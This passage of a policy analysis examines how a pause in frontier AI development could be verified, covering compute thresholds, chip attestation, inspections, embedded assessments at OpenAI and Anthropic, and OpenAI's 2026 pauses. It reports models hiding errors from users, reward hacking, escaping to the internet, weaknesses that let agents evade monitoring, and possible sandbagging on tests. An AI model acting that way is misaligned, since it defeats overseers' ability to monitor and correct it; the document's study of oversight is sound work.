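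Electricity is a useful second check on large sites. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 50,000 chips draw 75 megawatts, and somebody has to build the power lines. Satellites can photograph the construction and the cooling equipment. But 1,000 chips draw only 1.5 megawatts, which could pass for an ordinary business, and eight draw 12 kilowatts, as a house with electric heating might. A site that the verifier has found may be doing permitted work. War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require the owner of an identified site to produce logs of how it has used the machines.

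*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking those logs by tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps would store only a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and demand the data behind it, which the owner would send to a secure facility for checking. The owner couldn't substitute innocent data because its fingerprint wouldn't match.

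*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to use such recordings. The verifier picks an output at random and tests how well a permitted computation, run on the recorded inputs, predicts it. Someone could smuggle out the results of other work in whatever part of the output the computation can't predict. If a data centre sends out a million tokens a second, and a tenth of a bit of each token is unexplained, about one gigabyte of hidden data could leave each day. At that rate, a secretly trained model of 200 gigabytes would take six months to get out, but a page describing a new algorithm would take less than a second. So the method could be much better at containing forbidden models than forbidden research. It is also some way from use. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which sets out a similar system, expects critics to test the design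 on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

Chips could also provide evidence of how they are being used. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can attest to the software running inside it, and MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says this approach is closer to production than other hardware methods. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the startup Lucid Computing is building software that would run inside such an environment and confirm whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, while revealing nothing else. Another firm, Amodo Design, re-runs parts of a workload and compares the results. Neither method can detect training in a hidden data centre. A state could also attack the chips it owns, and AI Frontiers mentions extracting their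 secret keys and flipping their bits with a laser.

Mathematical proofs can replace some of the trust in hardware, but they require extra computing. In November, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a specific model produced a specific reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but that the overhead of proving is about 72 times per GPU compared with normal use. If a company proved one reply in a thousand, it would need roughly 7 percent more computing to serve its customers, which seems manageable. An evaluator could use FlashProve to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested, but not to rule out that someone trained another model on nearby chips.

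People may know about undeclared chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, and Scher would give AI inspectors a similar right to interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. An interview can reveal a project that left no trace in the company's logs, but the researcher may lie, and polygraphs are too unreliable to determine whether they did.

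Whistleblowers can report a hidden project without being asked about it. If 200 people know of the project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. Better incentives could raise it again. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A private evaluator can run a confidential hotline, but it can't give anyone asylum or a share of a fine. According to the United Nations, legal protection could also let staff credibly confirm their employer's claims. If Alder's staff can speak safely, their silence is stronger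 evidence that Alder has declared everything.

Private evaluators are well suited to checking from outside whether a company's new model is much better than its declared compute and known methods can explain. If it is, something may be missing from the declarations. Suppose Alder declares a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model performs like others that took 10²⁶ FLOP. Alder may have hidden about three quarters of the training, or it may have found a better algorithm. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate, partly because nobody can predict well how much capability a given amount of compute should produce.

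### Why a compute threshold wears away

The better algorithm is a problem even if Alder declares everything. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If they improve threefold each year, a run one ninth the size would be enough after two years.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months (95 percent interval: 5 to 14 months). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

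| Yearly gain | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |

The last column matters to Alder and Birch because their verifier tests only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. After the time in that column, a company could train a model as capable as today's largest without having to submit it for testing. The estimate also predates the recent automation of AI research. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the testing rule would fail in just over a year.

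The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise it regularly, using a broad set of capability tests, and lower it when a model matches an earlier one with less compute. They point out that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would hold for 30 days unless the governing council objected.

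But a lower limit makes hidden sites a bigger problem. With the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 29 days instead of nearly eight years. Alder and Birch, who declare only sites with more than 1,000 chips, would have to start declaring smaller ones. The alternative is to stop people improving the algorithms, but that means policing research that may need only eight chips.

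### What inspectors would do under an agreement between states

MIRI researchers accept both halves of this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval and monitoring required from 10²² FLOP upwards. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The upper threshold is strict even by 2025 standards, since the paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that amount.

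Intelligence services and police would first look for the chips, using sales records, power data, tip-offs and inspections. Each country would then gather its chips into monitored clusters, where inspectors would check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Auditors would work inside selected organisations and interview researchers. If another government had credible grounds for concern, inspectors could arrive within 24 hours. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections that a country can't refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

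Countries outside the agreement would be an obvious place to hide work. MIRI proposes denying them advanced chips and making it illegal for people from member countries to help with banned research anywhere. A government that pursued such research anyway would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware, and some governments may find that threat more alarming than the research.

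AI Frontiers relies more on people and less on new rules for hardware. Under its "whole-lab inspection", US and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to buildings, internal messages, code and computing records. An obvious objection is that this would give trade secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal them, because researchers change jobs, companies share discoveries on internal chat and spies can bribe insiders. This may be true, but a government that fears leaks could still refuse inspections that make spying easier.

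AI Frontiers compares its inspectors with the Russians and Americans who counted warheads on each other's bases. Those inspectors checked known sites. Both countries also used their own satellites and other intelligence to look for undeclared ones, and Scher points out that arms treaties from SALT I to New START forbade them to interfere with each other's monitoring. An AI agreement would need the same division of labour, with inspectors examining known laboratories and governments' own intelligence services looking for undeclared ones.

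War on the Rocks considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would each have to announce any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. They would not need to define capabilities research, but complete declarations would matter just as much, since the only thing to verify is that no large run went unannounced. Both would also need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

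*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) groups the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. It treats the three as complementary and calls for more research and testing before the two countries settle on any arrangement. China has some interest in the proof methods. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, favours tamper-evident records that the developer doesn't hold alone. But Free Times reports Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology and links this to a 2025 proposal by US lawmakers to track AI chips and disable them remotely.

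Private evaluators would mainly work as technical specialists for a government or a joint inspectorate. They could test models for unexplained gains, review code inside declared laboratories and help check the monitoring equipment. In China they would need a mandate they now lack. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. Many of the best-qualified Chinese experts work at private institutes. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, these institutes have no power to demand access to companies' most advanced models.

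### Whether the tools have to come first

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the effort is hopeless. In the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he contrasts AI with Cold War arms control and says that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Others conclude only that work on the tools should start now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation, and they want the government to speed up the development of verification technology. IFP, where Fist and Khan work, wants the US to use its dialogue with China to prepare the measures jointly. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* also holds that verification is necessary, though the company builds such tools. The company would combine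 them with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

AI Frontiers argues the opposite, that human inspectors and sales records are enough to begin with and better tools can follow. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) also calls for slowing down first, to allow time to build checks against covert development. MIRI adds that waiting makes verification harder, because better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* supports a position in between. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while rules for AI development in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

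Much of this disagreement is about how detailed a rule the inspectors must enforce. To check a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, they need to know the purpose of each job. Continuations, an investor's blog, argues for a "coarse but verifiable" agreement. The coarsest version would close the largest data centres. Inspectors could verify the closures without reading code, by checking that each site draws almost no power, counting the chips and sealing the doors. Governments could do this before network taps or self-reporting chips were ready. The closures would also cut off the customers and safety researchers who use those data centres, and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had moved the chips elsewhere.

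Analysts also disagree about how much a hidden Chinese project would matter. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draw on American advances, about twice the present gap, and reports that leading US laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute. It concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to slow down. If so, American companies could begin a pause with evidence only about one another, which their own government has the power to demand. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and think the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of a US pause.

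## Evidence from evaluators working inside the companies

A government can order Alder and Birch to hand over evidence about a pause, but someone still has to go inside the companies and interpret it. The closest existing practice is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. METR saw the need for such access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

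Evaluators carried out at least three embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI between March and August 2026, and OpenAI announced four pilots in November. All of them concern how safely a company builds and uses its models. None was designed to verify a pause, so they are relevant here mainly because they show how much companies will let outsiders see.

### Three assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI

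In March 2026, METR sent one of its staff to Anthropic for three weeks to test some of the monitoring and security around the company's own AI agents (METR 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, but in METR's view none of them severely undermined Anthropic's main claims about the risks of its Opus 4.6 model. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Several of them work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Alaga and Schuett developed their scheme for coordinated pausing.

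After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved and why. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI gave them two days on site at first and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The extra visits let them clear up questions and address shortcomings in earlier drafts of their report. They concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

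The three researchers could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They relied on datasets that OpenAI had compiled, so they had to ask how it had compiled them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. The material was far too much for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admit in their report have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

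A verifier reading Alder's logs would face the same difficulty. Suppose a banned job leaves ten traces in the logs and an AI agent has a 50% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the agent will miss all ten only about one time in a thousand. But if it misses them because Alder gave the job a misleading name, it will probably miss all ten. The verifier could measure how often the agent misses a violation entirely by planting known violations in a copy of the logs and counting how many it finds.

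METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August and that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses that agents could have used to escape monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

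CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports the researchers' estimate that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, so as much as a quarter of it could not have set off an alarm. Evaluators who test a model through an outside connection can't produce such a figure, because it depends on how the company has connected its agents to the monitor. The estimate describes the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system.

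During a pause, an agent running outside Alder's monitoring might start a banned job that no manager ordered. Alder could then break the agreement without knowing it, and its executives could tell the verifier in good faith that all restricted work had stopped.

### The four pilots announced in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they also support its commitments under the White House accord.

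Apollo will send six people for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims they will examine, all of them about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
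3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. The safeguards would detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. This gave OpenAI reason to bring in Apollo, which will get relevant code and datasets, results from reinforcement learning with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.

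Apollo's pilot is closer to a verifier's work than the other three because it starts from claims that evidence could disprove. The third claim is as hard to confirm as a claim that nothing is undeclared, because Apollo can vouch only for the agents whose records it can see. If the monitoring still had the gap that METR and Redwood found in the summer, the records of flagged behaviour would not cover part of the agents' work.

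Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring to get a high score. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit beginning in early December. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and to the models' raw chains of thought. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe.

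A developer's own tests can fail badly. Charnock and colleagues cite a reward-seeking Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus", which showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. If Alder's resumption condition relied on similar tests, Alder could restart with a model they had wrongly cleared.

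METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and the model's attempts at its tasks, and will decide what to prioritise within that run. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the alignment work will be less extensive than METR proposed in October.

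Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but Birch could not learn whether Alder had stopped from a report written mainly to help Alder's engineers.

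None of the four pilots had produced publicly known findings by the end of November.

### What assessors can ask and publish

Apollo may examine only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. These limits are reasonable for a study of subversion, since six people can't examine everything. In a pause, Alder could comply with the same terms and still train a forbidden model outside the agreed set.

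OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors approached by any other employee must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Few people who know of a hidden project will approach a verifier who must tell their employer before discussing it.

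Under an arrangement it calls formal attestation, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Alder's verifier that a banned training run is continuing under another name. Under Apollo's terms, the verifier could publish this only if Alder confirmed it or the verifier found the run independently. To find it, the verifier would need access to the records of all Alder's computing jobs. Without that access, it could report only that Alder had declined to confirm something. Birch might reasonably take this as a warning, but Alder might also have declined because the engineer was mistaken. The rule is reasonable because informal remarks are often wrong, but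 it works fairly only if the verifier can check them.

The rules on publication vary a good deal between the assessments at OpenAI:

| Assessment | What the evaluators publish | What OpenAI can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | A detailed report that also explains the significance of redactions | Any non-public information beyond the agreed description of the scope and terms |
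| Summer test of agent monitoring | A broad summary; OpenAI alone got the full 61 pages | Sensitive information, and the evaluators can't independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and unanswered questions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

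Transluce can write only about released models. A verifier's report with that restriction would be nearly useless, because a pause concerns models that a company is still training or has kept for itself. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so somebody outside the management will have a chance to act on them. But Birch wouldn't have a seat on Alder's board, so a similar arrangement wouldn't give Birch the findings about Alder.

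Redaction does less damage if the developer can't redact the verdict. Alder and Birch could agree that the verifier will always publish, for each clause, whether it found a breach, found none, or couldn't tell. Alder could then redact names, code and methods from the evidence without hiding whether it had kept its promise. Charnock and colleagues go partway towards this by recommending that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. They also mention an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, leaving the public to learn only that an assessment had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part in a pilot, but a company that had broken a pause would have a strong incentive to use it.

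### The dispute over employee-level access

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can use the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

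Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, adds that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. It contrasts the agreements with METR's October proposal, under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The strongest support for the critics comes from Transluce, a participant, which says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

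OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defends the arrangements as giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the relevant safety claims.

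The lack of settled standards reasonably explains why OpenAI started with pilots and why terms differ between assessors, but it explains the restrictions less well. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association in the field, had already published minimum conditions for credible assessments, and Transluce will use the forum's standard to document its own terms. Companies don't have to follow these proposals, but OpenAI could have started from them. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to host them, but agrees that they don't meet Altman's promise. He hopes they will lead to something better. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

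The word "employee" is part of the problem, because a large company doesn't let every employee see everything. Charnock and colleagues offer a more useful definition of the standard, under which evaluators should have the same access as staff who conduct similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Amodei similarly pledged to give evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams.

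That standard suits an assessment of risk, but it may be the wrong one for a pause. A senior alignment researcher at Alder may know how a model behaves without knowing what is running in every data centre. The staff who allocate chips know this, or at least have the records. A company could give outsiders everything its safety researchers see without showing whether it had stopped a training run, so a verifier would also need the same access as those staff.

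### Systems, staff and documents

Charnock and colleagues divide access into infrastructure, personnel and documents, and expect most assessments to need all three. An evaluator with direct access to infrastructure can test a safeguard instead of reading about it, and can find failures where two systems meet. METR said some of its findings at Anthropic would have been far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. But live tests can also set off false alarms, disrupt other people's work, or expose valuable methods.

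A verifier of a pause could avoid much of this disruption because it mostly needs to observe. The European Central Bank gives its inspectors read-only access to the systems of the banks they visit. Similar access to Alder's training jobs would let a verifier see what was running but not stop or alter it.

Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down, such as why a team runs a job at night or which safety check people usually skip. Evaluators can also compare employees' accounts with the official one. But people may censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel that the evaluator can't read. Access to messaging systems is particularly awkward because they mix relevant material with personal information and business strategy. This is a stronger reason to limit a verifier to certain channels than to deny it access to all of them. In a pause, the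 most natural channels to include would be those of the teams whose work Alder had promised to stop.

Internal documents show what a company's staff told each other before anyone outside asked. An incident log, for example, may show that a monitor failed even though the company had publicly praised it. Lawyers will worry about giving these documents to an evaluator, because courts can sometimes compel the evaluator to produce them. Charnock and colleagues mention a court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. AI companies have reason to worry too. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If Alder expects its verifier's notes to end up in court, Alder may write less down or dispute every request the verifier makes.

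The three kinds of access are most useful together. Suppose Alder describes a job as safety research in its project plan, and the researcher who runs it agrees, but the code trains a larger model to write better software. The plan and the interview would not reveal the problem, and the code alone might not show what Alder had claimed. With all three, the verifier would know what to ask, though it would still have to decide whether the project had a legitimate safety purpose.

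METR has also gathered evidence from several companies without placing staff in all of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and answered a detailed questionnaire. The companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but Charnock and colleagues note that METR didn't need their approval for the report itself.

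Asking several companies comparable questions is valuable in a joint pause, because Alder will care as much about Birch's answers as about its own. But a questionnaire can't replace access. If METR had only asked OpenAI what share of its agents' traffic the monitor could cover, METR would have had to trust the answer.

### How long to stay and when to arrive

An assessment can last for a fixed period, continue until the evaluators have answered their questions, or never end. A fixed period is easy to plan, but nobody knows beforehand how long the work will take, as the six-day investigation at OpenAI showed. Continuing until the questions are answered avoids that problem but may lead to arguments about when the evaluators have seen enough. With either approach, the company can change its systems before the next visit.

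Charnock et al. recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American bank supervisors keep a permanent presence in the largest banks. Evaluators who stay for a long time may grow friendly with the people they are supposed to check, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings.

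A pause strengthens the case for continuous presence. With 100,000 chips, Alder could complete a forbidden training run in 29 days. If the verifier came for three weeks every quarter, the ten weeks between visits would be enough for two such runs. The verifier might later find traces of a run, but Alder would have had time to delete them and would already have the model.

Unannounced visits make this kind of planning harder. If the verifier arrives on four random days a year, it has about a 28 percent chance of visiting at least once during a 29-day run. With 12 visits the chance is 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 36. These figures assume that the verifier recognises a run whenever it visits during one, which is optimistic if it has access to only part of the company. Fewer visits might be enough if the verifier also used each one to check past records that Alder couldn't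 alter.

Inspectors of food factories and nuclear sites often arrive without warning, but an AI company needs time to vet visitors, prepare devices and arrange access. It might even have to interrupt a large training run. Alder could avoid much of this delay by vetting a team in advance and keeping the team's accounts ready. The verifier could then combine a small resident team that monitors the records every day with surprise visits to particular data centres.

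The main obstacle may be a shortage of specialists. Keeping a team the size of Apollo's at each of five companies all year would require 30 full-time specialists, and Charnock and colleagues say relatively few organisations can do such work. Evaluators may have to take staff away from testing models, which verification also requires. Read-only access to training records would reduce the number of staff needed, since one person could follow several companies' records and call in specialists when something looked wrong.

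### What the pilots could add to the verification of a pause

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to also cover compliance with future pacing commitments, but their detailed recommendations concern the risks of companies' internal use of AI. They suggest starting a new kind of assessment with a trial for an agreed period and then moving to continuous access. The table compares the access in OpenAI's pilots with the access Alder and Birch's verifier would need.

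| Claim | What the pilots' access would contribute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No model has reached the trigger | Unreleased models, checkpoints and written reasoning | Every model above the agreed size, and tests of the dangerous ability itself |
| The restricted work has stopped | Samples from one large training run | A list of all training runs, scheduler records and compute logs |
| Allowed work is within its limits | Source code, and discussions with some researchers | The chip-hours and purpose of every job, and internal messages |
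| Nothing is undeclared | Conversations with approved staff | Chip inventories, cloud contracts, confidential conversations and evidence from outside |
| The resumption condition is met | Tests of monitoring, and reviews of the company's own safety tests | A check that the fixes work in the version the company wants to restart |

The pilots would help most with checking whether development can resume, since METR and Redwood have shown at OpenAI that outsiders with inside access can find ways around a monitoring system. After the company made repairs, a verifier would have to return, repeat the attacks that had worked and try new ones, because a patch may stop one exploit but not a similar one.

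Checkpoints would also improve the test for the trigger. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. If Alder's model takes over 12 of 100 networks at an early checkpoint and only seven at a later one, while mentioning the test far more often, the verifier should suspect that it is holding back. A verifier who received only the final version would see a score of seven, which would not set off the trigger. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, though, so a lack of such remarks would prove little.

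To confirm that restricted work has stopped, a verifier needs access that the announced pilots don't include. Large computing sites use a cluster scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which chips and when. Before the deadline, the verifier could get a list of jobs from the scheduler and compare the number of chips they use with the number in Alder's inventory. It could then watch the restricted jobs end, record their final checkpoints, and search storage afterwards for any later checkpoints. With continued read-only access, it could ask about any large new job on the day it began.

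By contrast, METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only one run. METR can learn a lot about how the model from that run behaves, and the checkpoint dates might show whether the run continued after a deadline. But without a list of all OpenAI's other runs, METR can't independently confirm that this one is the largest, and it wouldn't see a forbidden run elsewhere.

Some companies may keep records too poor to prove that they have paused, even if they have. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of compute. The parties would have to agree on what to log before the pause begins, since nobody can reconstruct missing entries afterwards.

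Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators test whether AI agents can obtain computing power that nobody gave them, and examine how the company tracks the computing power they use. The proposal is meant to stop agents from operating without permission, but the same test would also show whether an unapproved training job can start without appearing in the log.

Deep access would help less in finding undeclared work. Staff might mention a site missing from the chip inventory if they could speak without their employer's approval, but the verifier would still need evidence from outside the company.

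The records needed to verify a pause are not obviously more sensitive than what OpenAI has agreed to show. Scheduler entries would reveal the size and timing of its training runs, and perhaps its research priorities. Apollo will already see relevant code, datasets and the rewards used in training, from which a rival could learn much more about how to build the models.

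## Evidence from the pauses companies declared in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 and announced it. No public record shows that an outside evaluator confirmed the work had stopped, although METR and Redwood researchers were at OpenAI for part of the summer to study other things. The announcements are still useful because a verifier can ask which record would prove each statement true or false.

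### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI had paused on a small scale before. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended staff access to a model trained for long tasks because the model was failing in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The Hugging Face break-in in July led to a much larger stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks it also paused "reinforcement learning (RL) training on our latest models intended for deployment", and it kept its "largest planned frontier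 RL run" on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI gave two triggers, the break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the break-in. An outsider can't tell from this whether either trigger alone would have been enough.

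The second trigger comes closer to a conditional pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, already required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development once a model reaches the Critical level. But OpenAI both ran the tests and judged the safeguards. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. In its posts about the summer pauses, OpenAI doesn't name the person or committee that made the decision.

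In mid-August, OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the large run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, instead attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment. The post also reports good alignment results for Astra, but doesn't link them to the restart. A verifier who had recorded the August condition would have had to determine whether OpenAI had met it or replaced it.

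The description of the two-week pause also changed, and by September it covered "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". An auditor could turn the August wording into a list of jobs if OpenAI said which models it had intended to deploy. The September wording would be true even if OpenAI had stopped only one Astra job.

### The eleven days in September

On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused, in words the Press Trust of India quoted at the time, "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use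 (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models".

This was the broadest pause of the year, but its exact scope is unclear. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped. If it applies to all three activities, pretraining could have continued, since it doesn't involve tool use. The quoted sentence also didn't list the models. When the pause ended, OpenAI called the inference it was restarting "internal", so customers could presumably use its released models throughout.

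OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the training pause did not cover this model. Anyone can check that a company hasn't released a model, but this cancellation restricted very little research because OpenAI hopes to continue training from the same base model.

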